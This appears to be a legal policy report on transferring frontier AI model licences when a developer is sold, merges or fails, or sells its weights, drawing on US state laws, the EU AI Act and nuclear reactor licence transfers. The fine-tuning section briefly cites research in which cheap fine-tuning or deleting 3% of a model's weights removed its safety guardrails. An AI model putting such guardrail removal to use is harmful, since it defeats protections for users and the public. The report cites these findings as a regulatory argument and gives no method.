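# Transfer of frontier AI model licences when the developer is sold, merges or fails, or when its weights are sold

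## What would a frontier model licence cover, and how can a licensed model change hands?

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get a public authority's permission before training, holding or deploying one of the most capable AI models. In the international version, states would sign an agreement, and an international body would grant each licence to a single developer on stated conditions. But a developer can be sold, merge with another company or run out of money, and it can also sell a model while staying in business. A transfer rule would settle what happens to the licence and its conditions in each of these cases, including when the buyer is in a state that never signed the agreement.

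No international licence for AI models exists, so there is no record of how a rule for transferring one works in practice. The closest rules now in use come from nuclear reactor and radio spectrum regulators, insolvency law and export controls.

In the United States, where the leading developers have their headquarters, no federal statute requires a licence for a frontier model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers developers a voluntary government review before release and does not authorise mandatory licensing. Six companies have since made voluntary pledges to the White House on auditors and internal controls, as Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing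 System* that licensing has arrived without a statute, because the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models in June and OpenAI then held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 until the government agreed to it.

### Weights, licences and intellectual-property licences

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, put the cost of creating the most advanced models of that time in the tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished one was vastly cheaper. The files therefore contain most of what the developer paid for, and they can be copied like any other file.

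In this report, a licence is a public authority's permission to train, hold or deploy a frontier model. The holder is the person or company that receives it. A licence condition is a duty or limit that the authority attaches to the licence, such as a security standard or a ban on publishing the weights.

An intellectual-property licence, by contrast, is a private contract in which the owner of a technology lets someone else use it. *ccBT RAIL*, which the small software project ccBitTorrent attaches to its models, is a typical example. It defines the licence as the terms for use, reproduction and distribution, the licensor as the owner of the rights or someone acting with the owner's authority, and the model as including its learnt weights. No regulator is involved, so enforcement depends largely on the owner suing a user who breaks the terms.

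A firm may own every right in a model and still need the state's permission to send it abroad. The barrister Faizul Azman concludes in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that, under the United Kingdom's rules on exports, secret patents and foreign investment, owning the intellectual property in an AI model no longer guarantees the freedom to use, license or transfer it. Conversely, a firm could hold a public licence to deploy a model that it runs under contract but does not own.

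### What the proposals would license

In 2023, OpenAI openly argued for licensing, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework that would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body. As a condition of the licence, companies would also have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

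The fullest early treatment is a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They proposed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. The deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval. The developer would have to show that the model meets a set of safety standards, and would keep the licence as long as the model still meets them. Their reason for also licensing development was that, before release, someone may steal the weights or the company may use the model heavily internally. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and did not urge it for the models of 2023.

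In a footnote they add that a government could license either the activity or the entity. They do not pursue this distinction, but it matters a good deal for a sale. If the state licenses the entity, a buyer without its own licence presumably cannot run the model. A buyer has a better argument if the licence covers an activity, such as deploying one named model, because it can say that the sale has not changed the activity. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that borrows from American aircraft type certification, combines elements of both approaches. The regulator first authorises a particular firm to train a model and, after testing, issues a deployment card that sets the legal conditions for that model.

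In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a campaign group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, proposes that national regulators issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Cloud providers and data centres running above 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know their customers. This threshold is comparatively low, since a data centre running exactly at it would take about three years of continuous work to reach 10^25 operations. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which regulators would grant automatically unless the new product significantly raises the model's capabilities. *A Narrow Path*, the group's longer plan, adds international institutions to stop rivalry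 between states from undoing national controls.

The idea has recently returned to the US Congress. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime.

Neither of the two schemes described most fully here covers a sale. The section on licensing by Anderljung and colleagues has no rule for transferring a licence, although one precedent it cites, the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, requires most people who possess, use or transfer these materials to register with the government. ControlAI's regulator could take away the licences of a developer that broke the rules, delete its systems and prosecute it, but the scheme has no provision for a licence holder that sells its business,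 merges or goes bankrupt.

Under ControlAI's three licences, nobody decides whether the buyer of a finished model is fit to have its weights. The buyer has trained nothing, so on a plain reading it needs no training licence. The data centre where it runs the model may need a compute licence, but that licence concerns the machines and their customers. If the buyer builds a product on the model without making it more capable, the application licence is automatic. Any scheme that relies mainly on licensing training has the same problem, because a buyer of weights can skip the training.

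*Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* does provide for one kind of ownership change. In its licensing flow chart, an outside audit assesses the model's risks, after which the model is either released as open source or transferred to a national body or an international consortium that would own it and operate it safely. This step covers transfers to the public sector but not private sales, which are more likely.

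### An invented case: Lab A and Model M

Suppose that the international agreement exists. Lab A is a company in a member state, meaning a state that has joined. The licensing authority has granted it a licence to train, hold and deploy Model M, with five conditions:

1. Lab A protects the weights to a set security standard.
2. It stores them only in a data centre that the authority's inspectors can visit.
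3. It does not publish them.
4. It reports incidents to the authority.
5. It withdraws Model M from use if the authority orders it to.

The company and the licence are made up, but legislators and researchers have proposed similar conditions. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require enough security to protect a model from theft, and they would keep dangerous models from open release until developers can show that safe deployment is feasible. The pathogen programme they cite includes inspections. Incident reporting has advanced furthest into law. The frontier AI laws of California, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois already cover it, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The July version of a federal bill counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, according to the summary by Representative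 Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The order to withdraw resembles the power to shut down a model that ControlAI would give its proposed safety board.

Lab A can keep these five promises only for copies of Model M that it controls. So however the model changes hands, it matters where the files end up and which legal person has them.

### Five routes

A company is a legal person separate from its shareholders, so lawyers and regulators distinguish between direct and indirect transfers. In a direct transfer, the licence or the licensed asset passes to a different legal person. In an indirect transfer, also called a change of control, the holder remains the same legal person but someone else gains control of it.

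| Route | Who has the weights before | Who has the weights after | Does the legal person change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company's shares | Lab A | Lab A, under new owners | No |
| Merger | Lab A | The surviving company | Yes if another company absorbs Lab A; no if Lab A survives |
| Sale of the weights alone | Lab A | The buyer, and Lab A as well unless it deletes its copies | Yes for the weights; Lab A still holds the licence |
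| Insolvency | Lab A | Lab A under new or supervised management, then any buyer | Usually not until a sale |
| Intellectual-property licence with a copy | Lab A | Lab A and the other firm | No for Lab A; a second legal person gains a copy |

In a share sale, Company B pays Lab A's shareholders and becomes Lab A's owner. The files stay on the same servers, the engineers keep their jobs, and the name on the licence is still correct, so an authority that checked only the name would miss the change of owner. But Company B now appoints the directors, sets the security budget and can decide which of its own staff may log in. Control can also shift gradually, since an investor with a third of the shares and two board seats may have a lot of influence without owning the company. If Company B later copies Model M to its own data centres, a different legal person has the weights, which is a further,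 direct transfer.

A merger may or may not change which legal person holds the model. If Company B absorbs Lab A, Lab A ceases to exist, and its weights, other property, contracts and debts generally pass to Company B by operation of law, without a separate sale of each item. Whether the licence also passes depends on the law that created it. But Company B can instead set up a subsidiary and merge it into Lab A, so that Lab A survives with Company B as its parent. American lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger. The commercial result is much the same, but Lab A is still the licensed legal person. If a transfer rule applied only when the legal person changed, the parties could avoid it by choosing this structure.

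Selling the weights alone is physically the simplest route and the least like selling a factory or a reactor. Lab A sends Company C the files, receives payment and continues with its next model. Company C need not take on the inspected data centre or any of the staff who knew how to secure Model M. Lab A still has everything it sold unless the contract requires it to delete its copies and somebody checks that it has. The licence names Lab A, so unless it is transferred with the files, Lab A holds a licence for a model it may no longer have, and Company C has the model but no licence.

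Insolvency first changes who makes the decisions, and ownership may change later. When Lab A cannot pay its debts, an official such as a trustee or administrator may take over from the directors; in an American reorganisation the existing managers usually stay, under a court's supervision. Either way, the company's property must now be used for the creditors' benefit, and the weights may be its most valuable asset. The official may find a buyer for the whole business, or sell Model M by itself to the highest bidder. If there is no buyer, the files remain on a server, quite possibly one that Lab A rents and has stopped paying for, and the people who guarded them look for other work. Nobody is then left to keep the five conditions, even though no transfer has taken place.

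With an intellectual-property licence, Lab A stays in business, keeps its own copy of Model M and remains the holder. It gives Company D the weights and the right to run the model on Company D's machines. Ordinarily, a customer who buys access sends questions over the internet and gets answers back without ever having the files. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA on set terms. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of those terms. Meta could not get the files back, even though it had a contract. Lab A would be in a similar position if the authority ordered it to withdraw Model M. It could switch off its own servers immediately, but Company D's copy would keep running until Company D chose to stop or a contract or regulator compelled it to.

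## Do licence conditions follow the weights or stay with the company?

Lab A promised the authority that it would withdraw Model M if ordered to. Company C, which bought the weights, and Company D, which has a copy under an intellectual-property licence, made no promise to the authority. Whether Lab A's promise binds them depends on the type of condition and the type of law that makes it enforceable.

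A holder-bound condition depends on who the holder is. Before granting the licence, the authority would have looked at Lab A's security staff, finances and owners, and none of that passes to a buyer along with the files. A model-bound condition concerns the model, whoever has it. A ban on using Model M to design pathogens, for example, makes as much sense for its fifth owner as for its first. These labels do not come from any statute, and most real conditions turn out to be a bit of both. Lab A's five conditions divide roughly like this:

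| Lab A's condition | The part that fits any owner | The part that depends on the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights to a set standard | The standard | Staff, money and experience to meet it |
| Store them only in a data centre open to inspectors | The rule about where the files may be | Control of a suitable site, in a country that admits the inspectors |
| Do not publish them | The whole ban | Little beyond trustworthiness |
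| Report incidents | The duty to report | People who would notice an incident and know whom to tell |
| Withdraw Model M on order | The duty to stop running it | A holder whom the authority can find and compel |

Only the ban on publishing is almost entirely model-bound. The other four duties could apply to any owner, but the authority based its confidence that they would be carried out on what it knew about Lab A. If Company C signed the same five promises, it would take on Lab A's duties without having been vetted as Lab A was. The authority therefore needs a legal way to bind the new owner to the model-bound part of a condition, and it needs to make a new decision about that owner for the holder-bound part.

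### Why a contract stops at its parties

The easiest way for Lab A to pass its conditions on is to write them into the sale contract. Company C then promises to secure the weights, report incidents and shut Model M down when ordered to, and Lab A can sue if Company C breaks the contract. But Lab A has already been paid and may not want to sue a customer, or it may have gone out of business.

Licence conditions are even harder to enforce after a resale, because a contract normally binds only the parties to it, a rule that lawyers call privity. If Company C sells the weights on to Company E, Company E has promised Lab A nothing. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) makes the same point about AI companies' terms of use, which at most bind the people who deal with the company. Lab A could require Company C to get matching promises from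 any later buyer. If Company C doesn't, Lab A can claim damages from Company C, but Company E can go on running the model.

Trade secret law fills part of the gap. It can apply to a later recipient who knew, or should have known, that the files came from someone who broke a duty of confidence. It offers little protection against a good-faith buyer and none once the weights are public. After an outright sale, Company C may also share the secret unless the contract forbids it.

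A landowner can sell a field on the condition that nobody builds on it, and in many legal systems that restriction, called a servitude, binds every later owner. Courts have been much less willing to enforce such restrictions against later owners of movable goods. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel that anyone selling it for under a dollar would infringe the copyright. The US Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher impose that price on a shop that had never agreed to it. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Court held that a maker of printer cartridges could not use its patents to stop other firms from refilling cartridges it had already sold. At most, it had a contract claim against its own customers.

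The literature on these personal property servitudes gives several reasons for the hostility. Restrictions on goods usually aren't recorded in a register, so a careful buyer would have to investigate every item's history. Restrictions can also outlive their purpose, by which time nobody can find the person entitled to lift them. And sellers have often used them to keep prices high or exclude competitors.

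Some of this applies only weakly to frontier models, because there are few of them, the buyers have lawyers, and a regulator could keep a register. But the worry about competition applies in full. Henderson and Lemley collected terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others that forbid customers to use a service or its output to build rival AI. If courts let private restrictions run with weights, companies would seek the same treatment for terms like these as for a security standard. Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, rather than companies' own terms, should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

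Private terms also get lost in practice. Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share weights, and found that 85% came with an explicit intellectual-property licence but only 21% with an acceptable-use policy (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, 2026). Henderson and Lemley write that people also re-upload models with the terms altered or missing. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises businesses to check the licensing history of any weights they get through an intermediary. This evidence concerns models that anyone may download. A private sale of Model M would come with better paperwork, but the terms could still be lost or altered after several changes of owner.

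### Why doubt over copyright matters

Copyright would solve much of the privity problem, because it binds everyone. If Lab A owned the copyright in Model M's weights, Company E would need Lab A's permission to copy them, and it would almost certainly have to copy them onto its servers to run the model. Lab A could attach conditions to that permission and sue over a breach even though it had no contract with Company E. Open-source software licences work this way, and a US appeals court upheld the method in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). But the condition has to relate closely enough to the copying, and courts treat other promises in a licence as ordinary contract terms.

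But Lab A may not have a copyright, because American law requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think engineers are about as far removed from the finished weights as that person is from the image. They add that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and American copyright does not protect procedures.

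The best argument for copyright in weights is that copying an ordinary program in its machine-readable form infringes copyright, even though that form is only ones and zeros. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates what a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a protected compilation of its training data, since it usually collected that data automatically and does not own it. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but a buyer can use different software.

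Chae and colleagues note that there is no settled precedent on copyright in weights, though they too think it unlikely. The closest American ruling is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the inventor Stephen Thaler tried to register a work with his AI tool as its author. An appeals court refused protection because the work had no human author, as Penn Libraries explain, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026, according to Garrett Ham's blog. Lab A would instead name its engineers as authors. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), by Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, leaves open whether the engineers' choices are enough for copyright.

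The answer may also differ between countries. The United Kingdom has a copyright for computer-generated works. The government proposed removing it in March 2026, but it stays in force unless Parliament acts, according to the research firm AIMultiple. Under an international agreement, a condition that relied on copyright might therefore be enforceable in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

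Other people may hold copyrights in what the weights contain, because models can memorise parts of the books they train on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model counts in law as containing a copy of a book, copying the model, even by downloading it to a company server, infringes the book's copyright. Courts do not all accept the premise. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the UK High Court rejected an infringement claim over the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, AIMultiple reports. Where the premise holds, Lab A might need permission to deliver the files to Company C from novelists and publishers, who have no stake in the security conditions.

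Without copyright, Lab A must fall back on its contract, and in the United States even a contract claim may fail. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, a doctrine called preemption. Courts disagree about how far it goes, and some follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), under which an agreement between two parties nearly always survives. But in *Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. The website did not own the lyrics, and the court saw the claim as an attempt to control copying despite that.

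Lab A's contract with Company C is less likely to be preempted than a website's terms of use. In a 2024 ruling against the social media company X, quoted by Henderson and Lemley, the judge distinguished mass terms of use from a bargain between two sophisticated parties. A promise to pay also makes preemption less likely. So Lab A could probably enforce its conditions against the first buyer, but enforcement becomes harder if that buyer resells the weights.

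There is little evidence on enforcement. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting the weights, but gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

### What a statute has to supply

A legislature can impose duties on people who never agreed to them. To bind Company E, a statute would have to attach Lab A's model-bound conditions to possession of the weights, however Company E acquired them. It would also have to let the authority enforce those conditions without waiting for Lab A to sue. Putting the conditions on a public register would mostly answer the old objection about hidden restrictions. The statute would still need to provide for a review of the new owner, since it cannot transfer Lab A's competence. It would also have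 to specify whether the duties survive a free-and-clear sale, in which a court sells a bankrupt company's assets free of earlier claims.

California already has a small example of a duty that goes beyond contract. Its AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires generative AI systems to be able to mark their output as AI-made. A company that licenses out such a system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep this ability. If the company learns that the licensee has removed it, the company must revoke the intellectual-property licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes this last duty, so it applies whether or not anyone sues on the contract. But as worded, the duty covers licensees, so a company that bought the system outright would have a good argument that it is not covered.

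An American statute that banned later owners from publishing weights might also face a free-speech challenge. Courts have given some protection to source code, which programmers use to communicate with each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because they instruct a machine rather than a person. That comparison favours the regulator, although the paper adds that the context in which a company developed the model may matter. Security and reporting duties restrict publication less directly and should be easier to defend.

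### New York's rule on recipients, and its repeal

New York came close to making duties follow the model. As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 19 December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) placed its duties on a "large developer", defined as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the Act's responsibilities.

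Applied to Model M, the sentence on recipients would have covered Company C only if Lab A had kept no rights to the model, not even a right to use it for research. Company C had trained nothing, so the ordinary definition would not have covered it either. Neither would have covered Company D, which held an intellectual-property licence. A seller and buyer could have spared the buyer these duties by adding one contract clause that let the seller keep a right to use the model.

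The sentence also relied on rights that may not exist. If nobody owns a copyright in weights, it is unclear what a transfer of "full intellectual property rights" in a model includes. A court would probably have given the phrase some meaning, perhaps by reading it to cover trade secrets. A rule based on who has the files would have avoided the problem.

The legislature's intent is in some doubt. The sentence followed an exemption for universities doing academic research, and the law firm Baker McKenzie described it as part of that exemption. On this view, it was meant to stop a company from taking over a university's model free of duties. But the sentence used the words "a person", which on a plain reading includes a company like Lab A.

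The bill as introduced, on the New York State Senate's website, had two further safeguards that were not in the text Hochul signed. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto others in exchange for access to its products. The other would have let courts look past a corporate structure, such as a subsidiary with no money, that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

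On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the whole article, including its rule on recipients, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after signature, which Baker McKenzie calculated as 19 March. On those dates, the rule was nominally in force for eight days.

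### A buyer that never trains

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definitions do not mention a person who receives a model from its developer. The Act is not yet in force, so this is a reading of its text.

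In a share sale, Lab A is still the legal person that trained Model M, so its duties continue under Company B's ownership. If Company B absorbs Lab A in a merger, a court would probably treat Company B as inheriting Lab A's status along with its debts, although the Act does not settle the point. Company C bought finished weights and trained nothing, so it is not a frontier developer, however large it is. It does not have to publish a safety framework or a transparency report, or tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

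Section 1428 does contain a rule about sales. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It must renew the statement every two years, when its information changes materially, or whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". But this duty, too, falls on a large frontier developer, so when Lab A sells Model M, Lab A must renew its statement if it is large enough, and Company C has nothing to file.

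The renewed statement might not name Company C, because the details it must give (the developer's names, addresses, contacts and certain owners) all describe Lab A. The state office that receives the statements can demand more, and would have to do so to learn where the weights had gone. The Act sets no waiting period and gives the office no power to refuse a sale. That makes the provision weaker than a notice rule, under which the regulator learns of the transfer and the new owner accepts the existing duties.

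The ownership details are more useful for a change of control. A privately held developer must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. For a listed company the threshold is 50%. An investor could therefore buy 30% of a listed Lab A, possibly enough to steer it, without appearing on the list.

The Act's penalties probably do not apply to Company C. They cover "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure, which could be read to include Company C. But the same sentence refers to a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The Act also does not define "large frontier model". Even if the penalties did apply, the penalty for failing to file would be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's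 costs.

The revenue test can also remove duties while the weights stay with the same company. If Lab A's sales collapsed, its revenue could fall below $500 million, and from the following year it would no longer have to keep a published safety framework. Model M would be as capable as before, and a company short of money would arguably guard it less well. The legislature has made a duty that concerns the model depend on the company's revenue.

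### Does fine-tuning change the answer?

Buyers would usually fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on their own data. Under the amended Act, the computing used to train a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This might seem to bring Company C under the Act.

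Suppose Model M took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and Company C fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The total is 2.01 × 10^26, well above the threshold. On a broad reading, Company C has trained a frontier model and is therefore a frontier developer. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and Company C has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount. On this narrower reading, which seems to fit the words better, Company C remains outside the Act.

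The narrow reading has an odd result when a company changes hands halfway through a training run. If Lab A fails after 6 × 10^25 operations and a buyer finishes the run with another 6 × 10^25, the completed model is over the threshold, but the buyer's own share is not. The broad reading is also odd, because Company C would take on the full set of duties if it fine-tuned Model M for a day, but none if it ran the model unaltered.

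Both readings measure computing, which is a poor guide to what a new owner can do to a model's safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning removed the safety guardrails from a version of ChatGPT. In another study, researchers disabled a model's guardrails without fine-tuning by removing 3% of its weights.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider regulating such modifiers directly. They recommend starting with duties on the original developer, then adding targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They exclude anyone who uses a model unmodified, so their study does not cover a Company C that changes nothing.

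### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses nearly the same definitions as New York's RAISE Act. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York exempts universities and covers only models with a link to the state. SB 53 therefore also excludes a buyer that never trains, and it raises the same question about fine-tuning. California has no disclosure statement to renew, so a sale of Model M would not trigger even the seller's filing.

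SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if they work for a frontier developer. An engineer who moved with Model M from Lab A to Company C could lose that protection. Gluck notes that California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definition of "frontier developer". The department could use this power to raise the problem with the legislature.

The EU's AI Act centres on the "provider". For a general-purpose model, Article 3 defines this as someone who develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. "Has it developed" most naturally means commissioning a model, so the definition may not cover Company C, which bought a finished one. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes its provider, but the Act has no matching rule for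 general-purpose models.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if the original developer has clearly excluded the European market and another company builds the model into a system and sells it there, that company is treated as the model's provider. A company that modifies a model can also become a provider. The indicative test is whether it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. For Model M, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or 67 times what Company C used in the example. If the modifier cannot know the original figure, the threshold for the most powerful class of models is a third of 10^25 operations, and Company C would fall short of that too.

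The Commission intended the test to cover very few companies, and Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected hardly any modifiers to come within scope. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read "has it developed" more broadly to cover a buyer that sells Model M under a new name. Even that reading would not cover Company C if it bought the weights only for its own staff to use, because it would then have placed nothing on the market.

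## How do nuclear regulators decide whether a reactor licence may pass to a new owner?

Section 101 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to acquire, possess or use a reactor without a licence, so a buyer needs one even if somebody else designed and built the plant. The New York and California acts, by contrast, do not cover a buyer like Company C, because they regulate whoever trained the model.

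Under Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act, a buyer cannot lawfully take over a reactor licence without written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. The NRC must first obtain full information and find that the transfer complies with the Act. This consent rule, set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, covers transfers made "either voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly, through transfer of control".

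A rule with this wording would cover most of the ways Lab A could be transferred to a new owner. A merger that absorbs Lab A would be a direct transfer. A share sale would be an indirect transfer, and so would a reverse triangular merger, so the parties couldn't avoid the rule by keeping Lab A as a subsidiary. "Involuntarily" covers transfers the owner did not choose, such as those after insolvency. Only an intellectual-property licence that comes with a copy of the weights has no nuclear equivalent, because nobody can copy a working reactor.

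The NRC reads "indirectly" broadly. Its guidance page, *License Transfers & Mergers*, gives the creation of a holding company above an existing licensee as an example of an indirect transfer. A change at a minority owner can count too. A list of notices from the NRC (2026) includes an indirect transfer involving El Paso Electric, which owns about a sixth of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

Section 184 also lets the NRC consent to a mortgage or other lien on a reactor. Courts may then enforce the lender's rights, but only subject to the NRC's safety and security rules. A bank can therefore have a claim on the value of a reactor without any right to run it. If Lab A borrowed against Model M, a similar rule would let the lender force a sale to an approved buyer, but not download the weights itself.

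### From application to closing

Under the NRC regulation *Transfer of licenses* (10 CFR 50.80), the application must identify the buyer and describe its technical and financial qualifications as fully as if the buyer were applying for a first licence. It must also explain the deal and its purpose, and include an agreement to limit access to Restricted Data, which is mostly classified information about nuclear weapons and materials.

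The NRC may ask for the existing licensee's written consent, or for a court order showing that the applicant has a right to possess the site. Under the regulation, that right is subject to the licensing rules, so even if a court upholds it, the NRC still decides whether the applicant may hold the licence.

The NRC must then find that the buyer is qualified to hold the licence and that the transfer is otherwise consistent with the law and with the NRC's rules and orders. Under the regulation, it "will approve" the application if it makes both findings. The NRC does not consider whether the seller could have found a better buyer.

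A buyer that sells power at market prices must estimate its operating costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from. Utilities whose prices are set by a public authority are exempt, because they can normally recover their costs from customers.

The NRC does not review the reactor's design again, and in practice it reviews the buyer more narrowly than the regulation suggests. According to the NRC, transfers typically leave the plant's personnel, procedures and policies unchanged, so its staff mostly check finances and decommissioning funds. This is sensible when the workforce comes with the plant, but would be less so if the buyer planned to replace the operators. The regulation does let the NRC ask for more information on how the buyer would protect against radioactive hazards.

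Decommissioning means taking a reactor out of service and cleaning up the radioactivity. It happens after the plant has stopped earning money, so an owner could otherwise collect the revenue for decades and leave the bill to somebody else. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.75, sets a minimum sum. For a pressurised-water reactor, the commonest type, with a thermal power of *P* megawatts between 1,200 and 3,400, the minimum in millions of January 1986 dollars is

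75 + 0.0088 × *P*

A 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs 75 + 26.4 = $101.4 million in 1986 dollars, which the owner then adjusts upwards for the costs of labour, energy and waste burial. The money usually sits in a trust outside the owner's control, and the owner may assume that the fund will grow modestly. A buyer can cover a shortfall in other ways, such as a parent-company guarantee. The NRC may soon change these rules. *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), an article by the law firm Balch & Bingham, lists decommissioning funding among the subjects of a large revision that the agency proposed on 1 July.

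Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a transfer may affect can get a hearing if they raise an issue the NRC accepts as relevant and specific enough. In December 1998, the NRC (1998) adopted a separate, simpler hearing procedure for transfers because it reasoned that they mostly raise financial questions. Objectors had 20 days from public notice to request a hearing, and the staff could approve the transfer while a hearing was under way.

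A new rule changed that procedure on 3 December 2026. According to the investment newsletter Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, the rule moves licence transfers into the NRC's general procedure for informal hearings. It sorts cases into three tracks, with target completion dates between 147 and 262 days after the hearing notice. Hearings will start soon after the NRC admits a contested issue, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The parties will therefore have to do more of their work early, according to *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis' blog. That probably favours applicants, who know about a deal months before anyone else.

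Few disputes reach a full hearing. Gayed reports the NRC's estimate that about 15 licensing proceedings of all kinds will draw hearing requests each year, and that about a third will reach the evidence stage.

If the NRC approves the transfer, it issues an order that permits the parties to complete the sale within a set time, normally a year. The order may also add conditions. For example, an order of March 2026 let NextEra buy out the two co-owners of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. That order is valid for one year, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Fights Over Nuclear Plant Licenses*. When the parties close the deal, the NRC issues a conforming amendment, which puts the new owner's name on the licence and changes nothing else of substance.

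The new owner takes on the old conditions because it takes over the same licence, with the same technical limits and expiry date. The sale contract doesn't have to repeat those duties, and nobody has to rely on the seller to sue if the buyer breaches them. Section 183 of the Act also makes every licence subject to later changes in the law and in the NRC's regulations, so the buyer cannot keep the rules that applied when it signed.

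The procedure is now routine. The NRC's *Reactor License Transfers* reports that the agency has reviewed more than 115 applications since 1999. That figure covers all reviews, whatever their outcome, and companies presumably do not propose deals they expect the NRC to refuse.

### An ordinary sale and a contested one

In March 2023 the power company Vistra agreed to buy Energy Harbor, which owned four reactors at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Energy Harbor was the successor to a company that had left bankruptcy in 2020. In November 2016 the utility Entergy agreed to sell its closed Vermont Yankee reactor to NorthStar, a demolition and clean-up company.

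| Step | Energy Harbor to Vistra | Vermont Yankee to NorthStar |
|---|---|---|
| Companies announce the deal | 6 March 2023 | 8 November 2016 |
| They apply to the NRC | 14 April 2023 | 9 February 2017 |
| NRC issues its order | 29 September 2023 | 11 October 2018 |
| Deal closes | 1 March 2024 | 11 January 2019 |
| Time from application to order | About 5½ months | About 20 months |

Vistra's purchase involved both kinds of transfer. Authority to operate the plants passed directly to a Vistra company, while the company that owned them kept its ownership but got a new parent. The application also covered Comanche Peak, a Texas plant that Vistra already owned, because the deal created a new holding company above it with outside investors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which reviews power-company mergers for their effect on competition, took longer than the NRC. It approved the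 deal in February 2024, and the deal closed two weeks later.

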